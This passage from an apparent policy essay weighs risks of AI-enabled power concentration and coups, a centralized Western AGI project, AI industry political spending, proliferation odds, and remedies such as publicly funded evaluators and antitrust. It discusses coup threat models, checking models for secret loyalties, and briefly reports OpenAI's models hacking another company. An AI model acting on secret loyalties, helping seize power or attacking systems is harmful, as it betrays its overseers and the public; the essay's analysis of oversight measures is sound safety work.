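The argument applies even if the AI has no goals of its own and does exactly what its owner wants. It requires AI much more capable in military and political work than today's public models, and it assumes that opponents have nothing comparable. The fourth step is the hardest to reconcile with the current market, where trailing developers match the leading public models within months. A lead of a few months could still be enough if AI research accelerated sharply, and private models may be further ahead.

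The second and third steps depend heavily on governments. An army that keeps humans in charge of its weapons is harder to take over than one that gives a single AI system control of everything. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that military AI follow the law, that developers check models for secret loyalties, and that several institutions have access to the most capable systems.

Fewer developers would make exclusive access more likely. Reducing the leading developers to one would matter most, because two well-matched developers could each help detect or resist a coup by the other. Shutting down a developer far behind the leaders would matter less, unless it was the main supplier of models that everyone else could run.

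Forethought's research note considers a single Western project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Such a project would end racing between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete. It could leave fewer systems for China or criminals to steal, but it would be a more attractive target. The effect on the race with China is unclear, since a merged American effort could be faster or more bureaucratic, and China might speed up in response.

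A centralized project would concentrate power because it would have no domestic rivals and would probably work closely with the government. It would also have less reason to sell its best systems to others. Rules could require it to let other companies sell access to its models, or forbid it to lobby and buy media companies. But whoever ran the project could abandon such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. Forethought's best guess is that centralizing would be harmful on balance, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

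A law requiring approval before release could have a similar but smaller effect. If officials could use a new model while blocking its sale, they would have exclusive access during the review. Giving legislators and courts access too would reduce that advantage.

### Money and political power

A company can have too much political influence without planning a coup. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies is the greatest existential risk society faces. US companies are spending about $750 billion on data centers this year. Schneier and Sanders think the companies ultimately want the value that entire industries produce, including law, teaching and medicine.

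Schneier and Sanders worry that fights over individual data centers distract from this larger aim. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has 3,000 people, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township settled, which let the project go ahead. Schneier and Sanders want opponents to also demand taxes on AI computing, publicly funded election campaigns, and AI models under public control.

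Schneier and Sanders are most convincing on money in politics, because a company can pay for campaigns and lawsuits with profits from any market. Even so, AI super PACs lost some of their most expensive races in 2026. Schneier and Sanders are less convincing when they treat both sides of the campaign over AI safety as mostly marketing. OpenAI's models hacked another company that same month, so the danger is not just a story to make the products sound impressive.

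They also point out that capable models are becoming small enough to run on people's own computers. If that continues, it could reduce the concentration they fear.

### What if many people have dangerous models?

Spreading AI more widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it also lets more people misuse it. Suppose everyone who can run a certain model without safeguards has a one-in-a-million chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is then about 0.1% with 1,000 such people and about 63% with a million.

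Seizing power depends on having better AI than everyone who might resist, while making a biological weapon requires only a model that is good enough. A government could therefore give several companies and public institutions access to the strongest general models while keeping detailed help with biological weapons out of those models. Separating defensive from offensive uses would be much harder in cybersecurity, since the skills that defend a network also help someone attack it.

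The number of developers is also a poor measure of how many people have a dangerous capability. One developer that publishes its model's weights can give millions of people a capability that may reach very few if ten developers have it and keep their weights secure. Security requirements for the most dangerous models could reduce misuse without limiting the industry to three companies.

### Which remedies would help?

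**Rotating inspectors** should help if long relationships make them lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspected in turn. Federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners. The study found no sign that hopes of a job in banking explained the state examiners' leniency, so the benefit of rotation may come mainly from a second opinion. Few people are qualified to inspect AI developers, so a regulator could rotate only the head of each team. It could also copy the US rule that senior bank examiners must wait a year after leaving government before working for a bank they recently examined.

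**Publication rights** address the failure at Boeing more directly. Evaluators should be able to send the government a full report without the company's permission, and a public body should decide what to remove from the published version. It is reasonable to withhold details of an unfixed weakness that could help attackers, but a company should not be able to delete a finding because it is embarrassing.

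**Public funding of evaluators** has unusually good evidence behind it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment with 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Half instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. AI safety is harder to measure than pollution, so spot checks would be less reliable, but a regulator could still assign evaluators and pay them from a common fund.

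Schneier and Sanders's computing tax could fund six evaluators at each of thirty developers, which would cost $72 million. A 1% tax on Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure would raise about $400 million a year.

**Antitrust enforcement** could stop the leading developers from absorbing challengers through deals like Microsoft's with Inflection. It would do less about developers that grow by making better models, because that is legal. If a leader were broken up, each part would have to pay for its own frontier research. Antitrust cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the trial judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025.

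**Public compute** would give university researchers and evaluators an alternative to developers' computers. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public system called CalCompute. A budget of $1 billion a year would not create another leading developer, since Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about nine days. But it could pay for many independent safety tests, or for training many models as cheap as DeepSeek's V3. Evaluators would still need legal access to the leading developers' private models to test them.
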